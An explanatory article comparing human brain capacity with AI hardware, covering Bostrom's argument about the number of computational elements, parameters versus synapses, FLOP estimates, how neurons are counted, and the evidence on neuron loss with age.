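# Human and machine computing capacity: neuron numbers, ageing and the scaling of AI

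## The argument from a fixed number of neurons, and the terms it uses

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that receive signals from other cells and send out electrical pulses. A healthy adult cannot add a few billion more, and many people believe that the number falls with age. A computer's capacity is not fixed in this way, because its owner can buy more chips, and next year's chips will probably be better. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used this contrast for decades, sometimes to argue that machines can outdo people and sometimes to predict when they will. How well the contrast supports these claims depends on facts about brains, facts about machines, and whether the numbers used for each measure the same kind of thing.

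### Bostrom's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as one of ten advantages he expected digital minds to have over biological ones. The list also appears online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Five of the ten concern hardware, and the most relevant here is "number of computational elements". Skull volume and metabolism are the most obvious limits on how many neurons an animal can have, and cooling, development time and signal delay may also limit the number in larger brains. Computer hardware, by contrast, is "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits". A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and fast cables can connect it to more capacity elsewhere.

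The other hardware items support this one. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in under a second can take no more than a hundred or so steps in sequence. A microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles in a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, and light is millions of times faster. Bostrom calculated that if any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain has to stay below about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. A human brain takes up less than two litres, so skull size and food supply limit its growth long before signal delay does. Human working memory holds four or five items at once. Finally, brains tire after a few hours and begin to decay permanently after a few decades, and microprocessors do not. Chips do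 fail, but an operator can replace them and copy the software across.

Other writers have made the same case more briefly. *Plenty of room above us*, a 2011 essay, says that when we can't make circuits any smaller, we can add more of them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the case more heatedly in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective when OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was new. He wrote that artificial networks don't have to fit inside a skull that has to fit through a birth canal, so engineers can keep giving them more neurons and more data for as long as they have the computing power.

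Put at full strength, the argument has four premises:

1. Each person's computing capacity has a ceiling that is typical of the species.
2. That capacity falls with age, because neurons die.
3. Capability depends on the quantity of computing elements.
4. Machines face no comparable ceiling.

Bostrom claimed less than this. He wrote that brains decay, but left open whether dying neurons are the cause. He also listed nine other advantages, so his argument did not depend solely on the one about numbers.

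The species ceiling seems the safest of the four claims. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues that even if evolution or surgeons got round the constraint of the birth canal, adding neurons or speeding up their signals would soon run into physical limits. The claim that capability follows quantity is much easier to challenge. Stephen Wolfram relied on it in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), where he noted that a cat has roughly 100 million neurons and no language, while a human has roughly 100 billion and language, and asked what 100 trillion might make possible. But the passage in *Superintelligence* notes that human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains and only a fifth the size of sperm whale brains, which is a difficulty for this reasoning.

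For machines, "very high physical limits" is if anything an understatement. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates that a one-kilogram computer working at the bounds physics allows would perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. It would also be at about a billion degrees, and the paper compares it to a small piece of the Big Bang. Nobody is going to build one, and the practical limits of electricity, chip factories and money are far lower, but no law of nature restricts machines to the size of a head.

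### Two conclusions, one much easier to reach

People conclude from these premises that AI need not stop at human level. They also draw the stronger conclusion that neuron numbers can be used to work out how much hardware human-level or superhuman AI needs, often without noticing that this is a further step.

AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit* argues for the weaker conclusion stated in its title. The birth canal limited the size of human heads, whereas an AI can be the size of a warehouse. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans are only the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is little reason to think they are close to the best one. This reasoning depends on the human limit coming from accidents of biology and on extra hardware adding some capability. It does not depend on neurons dying or on a conversion rate between neurons and chips.

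A 2025 restatement of the argument relies even less on neuron numbers. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machines could come much closer to physical limits than human brains do. Most of their case is about speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not predicting what a faithful simulation of a neuron would require. Their calculation covers the information a spike passes on but not the work a neuron does in "deciding" whether to fire, for which they know of no agreed figure. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming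 To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The speed calculation is one of these thought experiments. It shows only that brain speed is not a physical maximum, but that is a good part of what is needed to conclude that AI need not stop at human level.

The stronger conclusion needs much more support. Deriving a hardware requirement from the brain means knowing how many machine operations one neuron is worth, and assuming that a machine with the right amount of hardware would do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, names Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil as the classic forecasters of when computer hardware would match the brain's. The basic objection to such forecasts is that hardware does nothing without software,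 and the right software might be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and offered further arguments in response, but popular versions tend to leave those out. When a news report suggested that Meta planned an AI more powerful than the human brain, the neuroscience writer Dean Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, replied that anything can be more powerful than anything if you ignore the specifics.

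### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron has a main body, branching dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage difference across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The far end of the axon branches and meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Carlsmith explains that modellers often represent the expected size of this change as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the history of activity in both cells, and these changes account for much of learning.

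Artificial neural networks copy little more than the outline of this. Their basic unit, also called a neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC). The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, calls such units "caricatures of biological neurons". The same article describes a maggot neuron whose only job is to signal that the body has stretched. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the maggot stretches, so its output shows how much the body has stretched as well as whether it has.

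The parameters of a neural network are its weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts until the network produces the outputs its makers want. For example, a small network might have three inputs, with the values 1, 0 and 2, all connected to each of two units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, then adds the results and its bias. If the first unit has weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25 and a bias of −0.2, its sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the second has weights of −1, 0.3 and 0.2 and a bias of 0.1, its sum is −1 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.5. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which would make the network's outputs 0.8 and 0.

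This network has two units and eight parameters, made up of six weights (one for each connection) and two biases. The gap between the number of units and the number of parameters widens quickly as networks grow. A network with six inputs and four units has 24 weights, four times as many for twice the units. Course notes from UBC use the example of a small colour image, 32 pixels by 32, which supplies 3,072 input values. Each unit connected to all of those inputs has 3,073 parameters of its own.

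A parameter is a property of a connection, and its nearest counterpart in the brain is the strength of a synapse. *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, makes a similar comparison, in which nodes stand for neurons and the connections between them "can be likened to synapses". An essay by the blogger farzandfz describes a widely shared image that instead sets the parameters of a large language model beside the brain's 86 billion neurons. That comparison suggests that a model with a trillion parameters is nearly twelve times the size of a brain. But the brain has some 100 trillion synapses, according to Andrea Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* (2026), so the same model has only a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

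Even synapses correspond only loosely to parameters. A bias is a parameter that belongs to no connection, and some networks use one parameter in many places. For example, an image network may apply a filter of nine weights at each of 784 positions in a picture, so nine parameters are used in 7,056 multiplications. A brain would need separate synapses for each position. On the other hand, a synapse keeps changing while a person thinks, whereas a trained model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs.

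### Counting operations

A count of parts leaves out how fast they work, so most serious comparisons count operations instead. A floating-point number is one that a computer stores as a set of digits and an exponent, much as scientists write 6.1 × 10^17. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers, for example an addition or a multiplication. The definition in the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. FLOP/s, with the stroke, means operations per second, and a comparison that confuses this rate with a number of operations is worthless.

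Running the small network once takes 12 FLOP, because each of the two units does three multiplications and three additions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps records of AI models, counts two operations per connection, which gives the same total. Training takes more operations because, for each example, the forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations. The usual rule of thumb for language models is therefore that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples, counting repeats.

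When a model's design is secret, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from the hardware. OpenAI trained an image model called ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak rate of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Training runs fall well short of the peak rate, so Epoch AI assumed that the chips averaged 30% of it. Multiplying the peak rate by 0.3 and by the number of seconds in 2,500 days gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

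Inference compute is the computation needed to use a model after training. Training can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and needed about 10^19, a billion times more, to train. An estimate of the brain's computing rate should be compared with inference compute, since it concerns what a brain does from one second to the next. It is much less clear whether the brain's training is one person's years of learning or the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before that. Quanta Magazine reports the same unresolved dispute over how to compare the energy use of brains and machines.

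FLOP/s also don't measure memory or how fast information moves, so a machine with more than enough FLOP/s can still fall short of a brain. Carlsmith cites Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a brain-scale simulation whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He could not store them, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### Orders of magnitude

Numbers this large are easiest to compare in powers of ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^11 and 10^14 differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. A doubling is about a third of an order of magnitude. Estimates throughout the subject are imprecise. Epoch AI labels an estimate of training compute "likely" when it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of ten in either direction, and estimates of the brain's computing rate vary more widely than that.

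On such a scale, it hardly matters whether a person has 86 billion neurons or 100 billion. Someone who lost a tenth of her neurons through ageing would drop by less than a twentieth of an order of magnitude, so the premise about dying neurons, true or false, has almost no effect on the hardware comparison between people and machines. The loss might still matter a great deal to her. The step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human one, a factor of three and a half, is only a little over half an order of magnitude, and Bostrom used it to show that minor changes in "brain volume and wiring" can have major consequences. Either capability rises very steeply with the number of elements, or wiring accounts for much of the difference, and we cannot determine which from a count of neurons.

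## How many neurons a human brain has, and why the number is limited

The estimate that a human brain has 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men and was published in 2009 by a laboratory in Rio de Janeiro. Before then, textbooks usually gave 100 billion, a number that nobody has traced to a measurement. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) recounts how published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before writers settled on 100 billion around 1991. A person counting one neuron a second would need about 2,700 years to count all 86 billion, so researchers count a small sample and scale it up. The two main methods for doing this give quite different results.

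### Slices and soup

Stereology, the older method, keeps the structure of the tissue. The researcher cuts a brain region into thin slices, picks slices at regular intervals, lays small counting frames on each, and counts the neurons inside the frames down to a set depth. Dividing the count by the fraction of tissue examined gives the total. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, used this method on a Danish cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and counted 325 neurons. They sampled 0.5% of the slices, 0.002% of the area and 38% of the thickness. Dividing 325 by 0.005 × 0.00002 × 0.38 gives about 8.6 billion neurons for one hemisphere, or 17 billion for both, so each neuron counted represented about 50 million.

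A sample this small has to be representative, but neuron density varies across the brain. In the Danish brains that Walløe and colleagues review, a cubic centimetre of cortex from the back of the head held nearly twice as many neurons as one from the frontal lobe. According to *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue*, stereology works best on small, uniform areas with clear boundaries, and a whole human brain is neither small nor uniform. Slicing also cuts through cells, so a researcher can count a nucleus twice if it lies across two slices. This error grows with the size of the nucleus relative to the thickness of the slice, according to *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis*. Modern stereologists avoid it by counting in three dimensions, but the work is slow and demanding.

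In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent described the isotropic fractionator, a method that deals with the unevenness by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid ("isotropic" means the same throughout). Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) used it on whole human brains in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*. They hardened each brain in fixative, separated the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum (the structure at the back of the brain) from the rest, and cut the parts into pieces small enough for a glass grinder. Grinding in detergent breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid. A fluorescent dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei visible, so a researcher can count them in a tiny known volume and calculate the total for the flask. The researcher then uses an antibody to label NeuN,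 a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in those of other brain cells, and checks at least 500 nuclei to find the proportion that came from neurons. If a flask holds 20 billion nuclei and 45% carry the label, the tissue had 9 billion neurons. Each brain took four to six weeks.

Some neurons lack NeuN, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. This matters little for the total, because there are only about 28 million Purkinje cells, compared with tens of billions of granule cells, the very small neurons that fill most of the cerebellum. Damage to nuclei is a more serious worry. According to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, grinding may rupture them and make the counts too low. The result also depends on where the brain is cut, and *Total Number Is Important* lists the need for accurate dissection among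 the method's serious limitations. Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had not removed a consistent length of it.

### Four men and five women

The four men had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71, without neurological disease or cognitive impairment. Their brains held 86.1 billion neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Most of these were granule cells in the cerebellum, which held 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the total, in a tenth of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex and the white matter beneath it made up 82% of the mass and held 16.3 billion neurons, or 19% of the total. Nearly all of the cortex is neocortex, the folded outer sheet on which language, planning and reasoning largely depend.

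Azevedo and colleagues kept the 71-year-old in the sample because his brain had about as many cells as the others. Keeping a subject because his result is similar to the others makes a sample look more uniform than the population is, and with only four subjects, one such choice could matter.

Four years later, Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues (2013), in *Cell number changes in Alzheimer's disease relate to dementia*, used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84, the healthy controls in their study, and found an average of 67.3 billion neurons. They counted the left half of each brain and doubled the result, because they needed the right half for diagnosis.

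Goriely calculated what such small samples can show about people in general. A sample's average differs by chance from the population's average, and the standard error measures the likely size of that difference. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of subjects, so for the four men it is 8.1 ÷ √4, or 4.05 billion. In a large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. With only four brains, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the multiplier rises to 3.182. The margin is then 3.182 × 4.05, or about 13 billion, and the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion, just below the old figure of 100 billion. For the women, with a standard deviation of 4.6 billion and a multiplier of 2.776, the interval runs from about 61 to 73 billion. Both intervals are for the population average, and individual counts would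 vary more widely.

The two studies' averages differ by nearly 19 billion neurons, about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance in picking subjects is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509, and scaling up by weight would raise their average to 78.6 billion neurons. But Goriely found no clear relation between weight and neuron number among the five women. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, held 72 billion neurons, and one of 1,386 grams held 62 billion. Sex is not a promising explanation either. *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers*, a later study by Lent's group, counted cells in 31 cerebella and found no difference between men's and women's. Healthy ageing seems to remove few neurons.

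Most of the gap is in the cerebellum, where the women had about 54 billion neurons and the men 69 billion. Goriely suggests that undetected systematic errors may explain the difference. One possible source is a change in laboratory procedure between the studies. Azevedo and colleagues refrigerated the tissue, while Andrade-Moraes and colleagues froze it and ground it with a motorised machine.

Two replies appeared in 2025. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure and the technique, stressed how complicated post-mortem work on human brains is, and recommended caution in using neuron numbers. That difficulty explains only why the samples are small. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld, who has reviewed the history of brain cell counts with Herculano-Houzel,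 agreed that it would be absurd to say that every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons. He thinks people simply vary and rough estimates are still worth having. Goriely had already answered that variation large enough to explain the gap should also have appeared within each group. The blog post adds that some of the women may have been short of food as children because of the Second World War. The dates fit badly, since the study came out in 2013 and the two oldest women, who died at 82 and 84, must have been born by 1931.

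### The methods disagree

Counting neurons in more brains would narrow Goriely's intervals, but it wouldn't resolve a larger disagreement between studies. Walløe and colleagues report a stereological study of 19 men in which the cerebellum alone held about 109 billion granule cells, more than the number of neurons Azevedo and colleagues found in the whole brain. In *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) found an average of 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men. Adding the two figures for men gives a total of at least 130 billion neurons in the whole brain.

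The fractionator gives much lower numbers for the cortex as well. In *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023) found an average of 10.2 billion cortical neurons in 43 cognitively healthy brains, about half the Danish figure. They left out the inner part of the temporal lobe, but the hippocampus and amygdala, which lie there, hold only about 0.3 billion neurons. The table excludes white matter from the cortical numbers, so its figure for the four men is below 16.3 billion.

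| Study | Method | Brains | Cortex (billion neurons) | Cerebellum (billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azevedo and colleagues | Fractionator | 4 men | 12.4 | 69 |
| Andrade-Moraes and colleagues | Fractionator | 5 women | 11.8 | about 54 |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues | Fractionator | 32 men, 11 women | 10.2 | not counted |
| Pakkenberg and Gundersen | Stereology | 94 men and women | 19 (women), 23 (men) | not counted |
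| Study reported by Walløe and colleagues | Stereology | 19 men | not counted | 109 |

Neither technique seems wrong in principle. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports matching estimates from stereology and two versions of the fractionator, all applied to the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee. Walløe and colleagues, who are stereologists, accept that the fractionator can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly. The four cerebra they studied averaged 19 billion neurons, not far from the 17 billion that Azevedo and colleagues found outside the cerebellum. The disagreement between human counts may therefore come from the choice of subjects, the dissection or the handling of the tissue, but nobody has established the cause. The evidence supports a range of 60 to 130 billion neurons for an adult brain, with 86 billion as a reasonable middle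 figure. The top of that range is little more than twice the bottom.

### How much people differ

Pakkenberg and Gundersen studied 94 brains from the general Danish population, aged 18 to 93, and found between 14.7 and 32.0 billion neurons in the neocortex. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives a range of 10 to 25 billion for an older stereological study of 111 people, and 7.2 to 14.4 billion for the 43 brains that Castro-Fonseca and colleagues counted. The averages in these three studies differ by a factor of two, but in each study the highest count is at least twice the lowest.

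Some of this spread is error. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues note that nobody examined the Danish brains under the microscope for signs of degenerative disease, so a few of the low counts may come from people who were ill. Imprecise counting can't explain much of the spread, at least for stereology, because Walløe and colleagues put that method's error for a single cerebrum at about 5%. The extremes also exaggerate how much two people usually differ. The standard deviation among the 43 brains was 1.7 billion neurons, and two people picked at random from such a group would differ by about 1.9 billion on average, a little under a fifth of the typical count.

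This makes it harder to define a species-typical ceiling. The premise makes better sense as a claim about a range, because people live ordinary lives well above and below the average. In the sample of 43, one cognitively healthy man had a brain of 1,775 grams and one cognitively healthy woman had a brain of 976 grams. In all three studies the highest count was roughly one and a half times the average, and nobody came close to three times it. A range with an upper end is enough for the contrast with machines, but it is less useful to a forecaster who wants one number for human-level hardware, because a machine built to match one healthy adult's cortex, neuron for neuron, might have only half as many neurons as another healthy adult's.

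### When the neurons form

A person's place in that range depends mostly on what happens before birth and in early childhood. Neocortical neurons come from dividing cells near the fluid-filled spaces deep in the fetal brain, and travel outwards along the fibres of supporting cells. The first to arrive form the deep layers of the cortex, and later ones pass them to form the layers above. Cell counts in fetuses suggest that neuron production continues for some weeks after the middle of pregnancy, which is about when researchers used to think it ended. The future neocortex has about 7 billion cells of all kinds at 22 weeks and 29 billion at term. Walløe and colleagues estimate that it has about 20 billion neurons at term, which is close to the adult number by the same method.

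The cerebellum develops much later. In a study of 14 children who had died in their first year, the number of granule cells in each half of the cerebellum rose from 5.9 billion at one month to 37.6 billion at ten or eleven months. For the whole cerebellum, that is a rise from about 12 billion to 75 billion, or more than 200 million new neurons a day. Walløe and colleagues estimate that about 85% of granule cells form after birth. Since most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, most of a person's neurons form after birth, though few of those in the neocortex do.

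After this the supply nearly stops. Whether adults make any new neurons at all is disputed, but nobody has found them adding billions.

### Why there aren't more

That timetable explains why an adult can't grow a bigger brain, but not why humans evolved roughly this number of neurons and no more. Biologists have proposed several reasons, though the quality of the evidence varies widely.

The best-known proposed limit is the birth canal, which Scientific American describes as something anthropologists have speculated about. A newborn's brain weighs about 409 grams, 30% of its adult weight, compared with 41% in chimpanzees and 65% in macaques. Humans therefore avoid much of the problem by growing their brains after birth. The pelvis could still limit the number of neurons in the neocortex, because they have to be in place by term. But about 20 billion neocortical neurons fit into that 409-gram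 brain, along with only 5.5 billion of the supporting cells called glia. Adults have five to seven times as many neocortical glia. Head size at birth is therefore a poor guide to the number of neurons an adult will have, and the idea that birth sets the limit is still conjecture.

The brain's energy use is better established. The brain is 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. In newborns it uses 65%, and in chimpanzees 9 to 13%. Herculano-Houzel argues from such figures that food limited the number of neurons in our ancestors. Great apes, with 20 to 40 billion neurons, may spend eight hours a day foraging, and she believes humans could support 86 billion only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available.

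That history depends on neuron numbers for extinct species, which researchers infer from the volume of fossil skulls and the proportions found in living primates. The same reasoning predicts 24 billion cortical neurons for modern humans, more than the average in any of the four counting studies listed in Pittella's review. Pittella also cites work on the openings in the skull and neck through which the brain's arteries pass, which suggests that the brain's energy use varies regardless of its number of neurons. Although the brain's high energy use has been measured, the idea that cooking let humans get past a limit on neuron numbers is a hypothesis. Food also can't be what limits neuron numbers in people who have plenty of it, since eating more does not give them more neurons.

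Wiring takes up space as well as energy. As brains get larger from one species to the next, white matter, which consists of axons, grows in volume faster than grey matter, where the cell bodies are. Signals have further to travel and take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that a law of diminishing returns from adding brain cells is "very likely", but nobody has measured the point at which another billion neurons would stop being useful.

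How large a brain and body an animal needs for a given number of neurons depends on the size of those neurons. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so doubling the brain's mass adds only about 60% more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small, and doubling the mass roughly doubles the number. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain of more than 45 kilograms and a body of 109 tonnes, while a primate with the same number would need a 1.45-kilogram brain and a 73-kilogram body. The rodent figures are only a rough guide because they go far beyond the size of any real rodent.

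By the same primate rule, a brain with twice as many neurons as the four men's would weigh about three kilograms. If its energy use also doubled, it would use a third of the body's resting energy instead of a fifth. This would be a heavy burden, and birth would be harder and signal delays longer, but these calculations don't show that such a brain is impossible.

Heat limits how far neurons can shrink to fit more into the same skull. Protein channels produce an axon's pulses, and heat alone can open them by accident. These accidental openings average out when an axon has many channels, but a thin axon has few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel opening by accident can set off a false spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would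 produce more than a hundred. These figures come from a model of the channels, but they suggest that evolution could not make the brain's wiring much finer than it is.

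## Neuron loss and renewal in adult life

The idea that people lose computing capacity because their neurons die comes largely from cell counts by the anatomist Harold Brody. In 1955 he compared slices of cortex from people who had died between the ages of 18 and 95. He found that the density of neurons, meaning the number in a given volume of tissue, fell by half over adult life in one fold of the frontal lobe and one of the temporal lobe. It fell by 20 to 30% in the visual cortex and in the strip that controls movement, and he detected no significant loss in two other areas. *Are Neurons Lost from the Primate Cerebral Cortex during Normal Aging?* (Peters et al., 1998) reviews Brody's study and the work that followed. His result was widely publicised, and at least five more groups reported similar declines in the 1970s and early 1980s. B. G. Cragg, who found the same density in old and young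 brains, seems to have been the only researcher of that period to disagree.

*Significant loss of neurons is a normal part of ageing* (Jarrett, 2017) is named after the myth it corrects. Jarrett gives the old textbook figures as a loss of about 1% of neurons a year and 35 to 55% by old age. These figures are consistent, since losing 1% of the remaining neurons every year removes 45% between the ages of 20 and 80. Most of the studies behind them were of animals. Jarrett's article summarises a review by von Bartheld, who speculates that the belief in this loss may have contributed to a rise in suicidal thoughts among older people in the 1970s and 1980s.

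### How an intact brain can seem to lose neurons

Counting neurons on a microscope slide gives their density. To get the total, a researcher has to multiply that density by the volume of the whole structure, measured in the same condition as the tissue on the slide, because preparing tissue for the microscope shrinks it. The anatomist Herbert Haug, who examined more than 120 brains over eight years, concluded that young brains shrink by as much as 15% more than old ones.

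Suppose a young person and an old person each have 10 billion neurons in 500 cubic centimetres of cortex. During preparation, the old cortex shrinks to 400 cubic centimetres and the young one to 340, which is 15% less than the old one.

| | Young brain | Old brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the cortex | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Volume when fresh | 500 cm³ | 500 cm³ |
| Volume after preparation | 340 cm³ | 400 cm³ |
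| Neurons per cm³ on the slide | 29.4 million | 25 million |

Multiplying each brain's density by its shrunken volume gives 10 billion neurons for both, but comparing the slides alone would suggest that ageing had removed 15% of them. When Haug corrected for shrinkage, he found that neurons in some areas of the cortex were more densely packed in old people than in young ones. Those areas had also become smaller with age, and he concluded that the total number of neurons had not changed.

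Shrinkage can't explain all of Brody's result. A 15% difference in volume produces a 15% error, but he reported losses of 50%. Even if the extra 15% applied to each of length, width and depth, the old tissue would look only 39% less dense.

Part of the remainder may come from the size of the neurons. In 1987 Robert Terry's group examined 51 brains from people aged 24 to 100, all screened for disease, and found that large neurons shrink with age while density stays the same. Simple counts on slices are biased towards large cells, so they would miss more of an old person's neurons. The early researchers corrected for this, but they had to assume a shape for the cells.

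Terry also suspected that some of the earlier samples had included people with Alzheimer's disease. Bradley Hyman, a neurologist and one of Peters's co-authors, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Aging Brains Lose Less Than Thought* that the older studies mixed healthy and diseased brains, and that the averages made it look as if everyone lost neurons.

Jarrett's article gives a different explanation, that the early researchers failed to allow for brains shrinking with age. But that mistake would have had the opposite effect. If a cortex shrinks but keeps its neurons, they become more tightly packed, and a density count makes the old brain seem to have more neurons than the young one. Density counts can hide real losses in the same way. *Total Number Is Important* describes a study in which people with schizophrenia had 40% fewer neurons than healthy people in part of the thalamus, a relay station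 deep in the brain, though many earlier studies had found no difference in density.

### Counts of the whole cortex

Pakkenberg and Gundersen avoided the density error by estimating the total number of neocortical neurons in each of their 94 Danish brains. Neuron density did not vary with age, but the volume of the neocortex did, and the total was 9.5% lower at age 93 than at 18. Walløe and colleagues convert this into a "loss" of about 85,000 neurons a day, or roughly one a second. They rightly put the word in quotation marks, since the study compared people of different ages and did not measure loss in any individual.

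The daily figure of 85,000 neurons is slightly too high for the ages usually given with it. From 18 to 93 is 75 years, or about 27,400 days, so the total loss would be 2.3 billion neurons. That is 9.5% of about 24.5 billion, which is more than the average starting number for either sex. BioNumbers' *Average decrease in number of cortical neurons from age 20 to 90* gives the same percentage and daily loss over 70 years. This works for men, who start with an average of 23 billion, because 9.5% of 23 billion divided by 25,600 days is about 85,000. For women, who start with 19 billion, the same calculation gives about 71,000. These differences don't matter much. The daily rate describes the same loss as the percentage but sounds far more alarming. At 85,000 a day, a man would lose about one neocortical neuron in 740 each year.

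The 9.5% loss also applies only to the neocortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons. If the rest of the brain lost none, a person would end a long life with about 98% of the neurons she had at 20.

Later counts found less change, or no statistically significant change. Fabricius, Jacobsen and Pakkenberg (2013), in *Effect of age on neocortical brain cells*, compared three groups of women by age at death. The eight who died aged 65 to 75 averaged 17.9 billion neocortical neurons, the eight aged 76 to 85 averaged 18.1 billion, and the seven aged 94 to 105 averaged 16.3 billion. The differences were not statistically significant, and in the abstract they call the result encouraging for people who live that long.

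These samples are too small to show that nothing is lost. The oldest group had 9% fewer neurons than the youngest, while the Danish trend predicts a drop of only about 4% over the roughly 30 years between them. The standard error of the difference, estimated from the spread within each group, is about 1.8 billion neurons, slightly more than the difference itself. The results are therefore compatible with no loss and also with a loss several times larger than the trend predicts. People who reach 100 are also unusual, and Walløe and colleagues suggest that they may have started with more neurons than their peers or lost fewer.

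The 43 brains in which Castro-Fonseca and colleagues counted neurons have a similar limitation. The subjects were aged 25 to 87, but only nine were over 70, and the researchers had excluded 12 other brains because of visible abnormalities or signs of disease under the microscope. They found almost no correlation between age and the number of cortical neurons (−0.08, where −1 would be a perfect decline), and concluded that the cortex keeps its neurons in typical ageing. But even a weak correlation can accompany a meaningful loss. Multiplying −0.08 by the standard deviation of the neuron counts, 1.7 billion, and dividing by that of the ages, about 14.5 years, gives a decline of 9 million neurons a year. Over the 62 years between the youngest and oldest subjects, that is about 0.6 billion neurons, or 6%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about a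 quarter to a gain of about a sixth.

So the Brazilian study is consistent with the Danish figure of 9.5%, though people often cite the two as opposites. Both rule out the old textbook figures of 35 to 55%. Von Bartheld combined the modern studies and estimated a loss of 2 to 4% over a lifetime. That is a sensible central estimate, but the counts behind it are too imprecise to support such a narrow range. A range of zero to 10% for the cortex of a healthy person is easier to defend.

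### Why reviewers disagree about the Danish brains

Researchers disagree about the 9.5% difference in neuron number reported in the 1997 study of 94 Danish brains. Walløe and colleagues treat it as a real effect of age, while *Total Number Is Important* cites the study as having found no significant decrease. Pittella accepts the difference but suggests that undetected disease could explain it. Peters and colleagues doubt that a difference of up to 10% means much when healthy people can differ by 100%.

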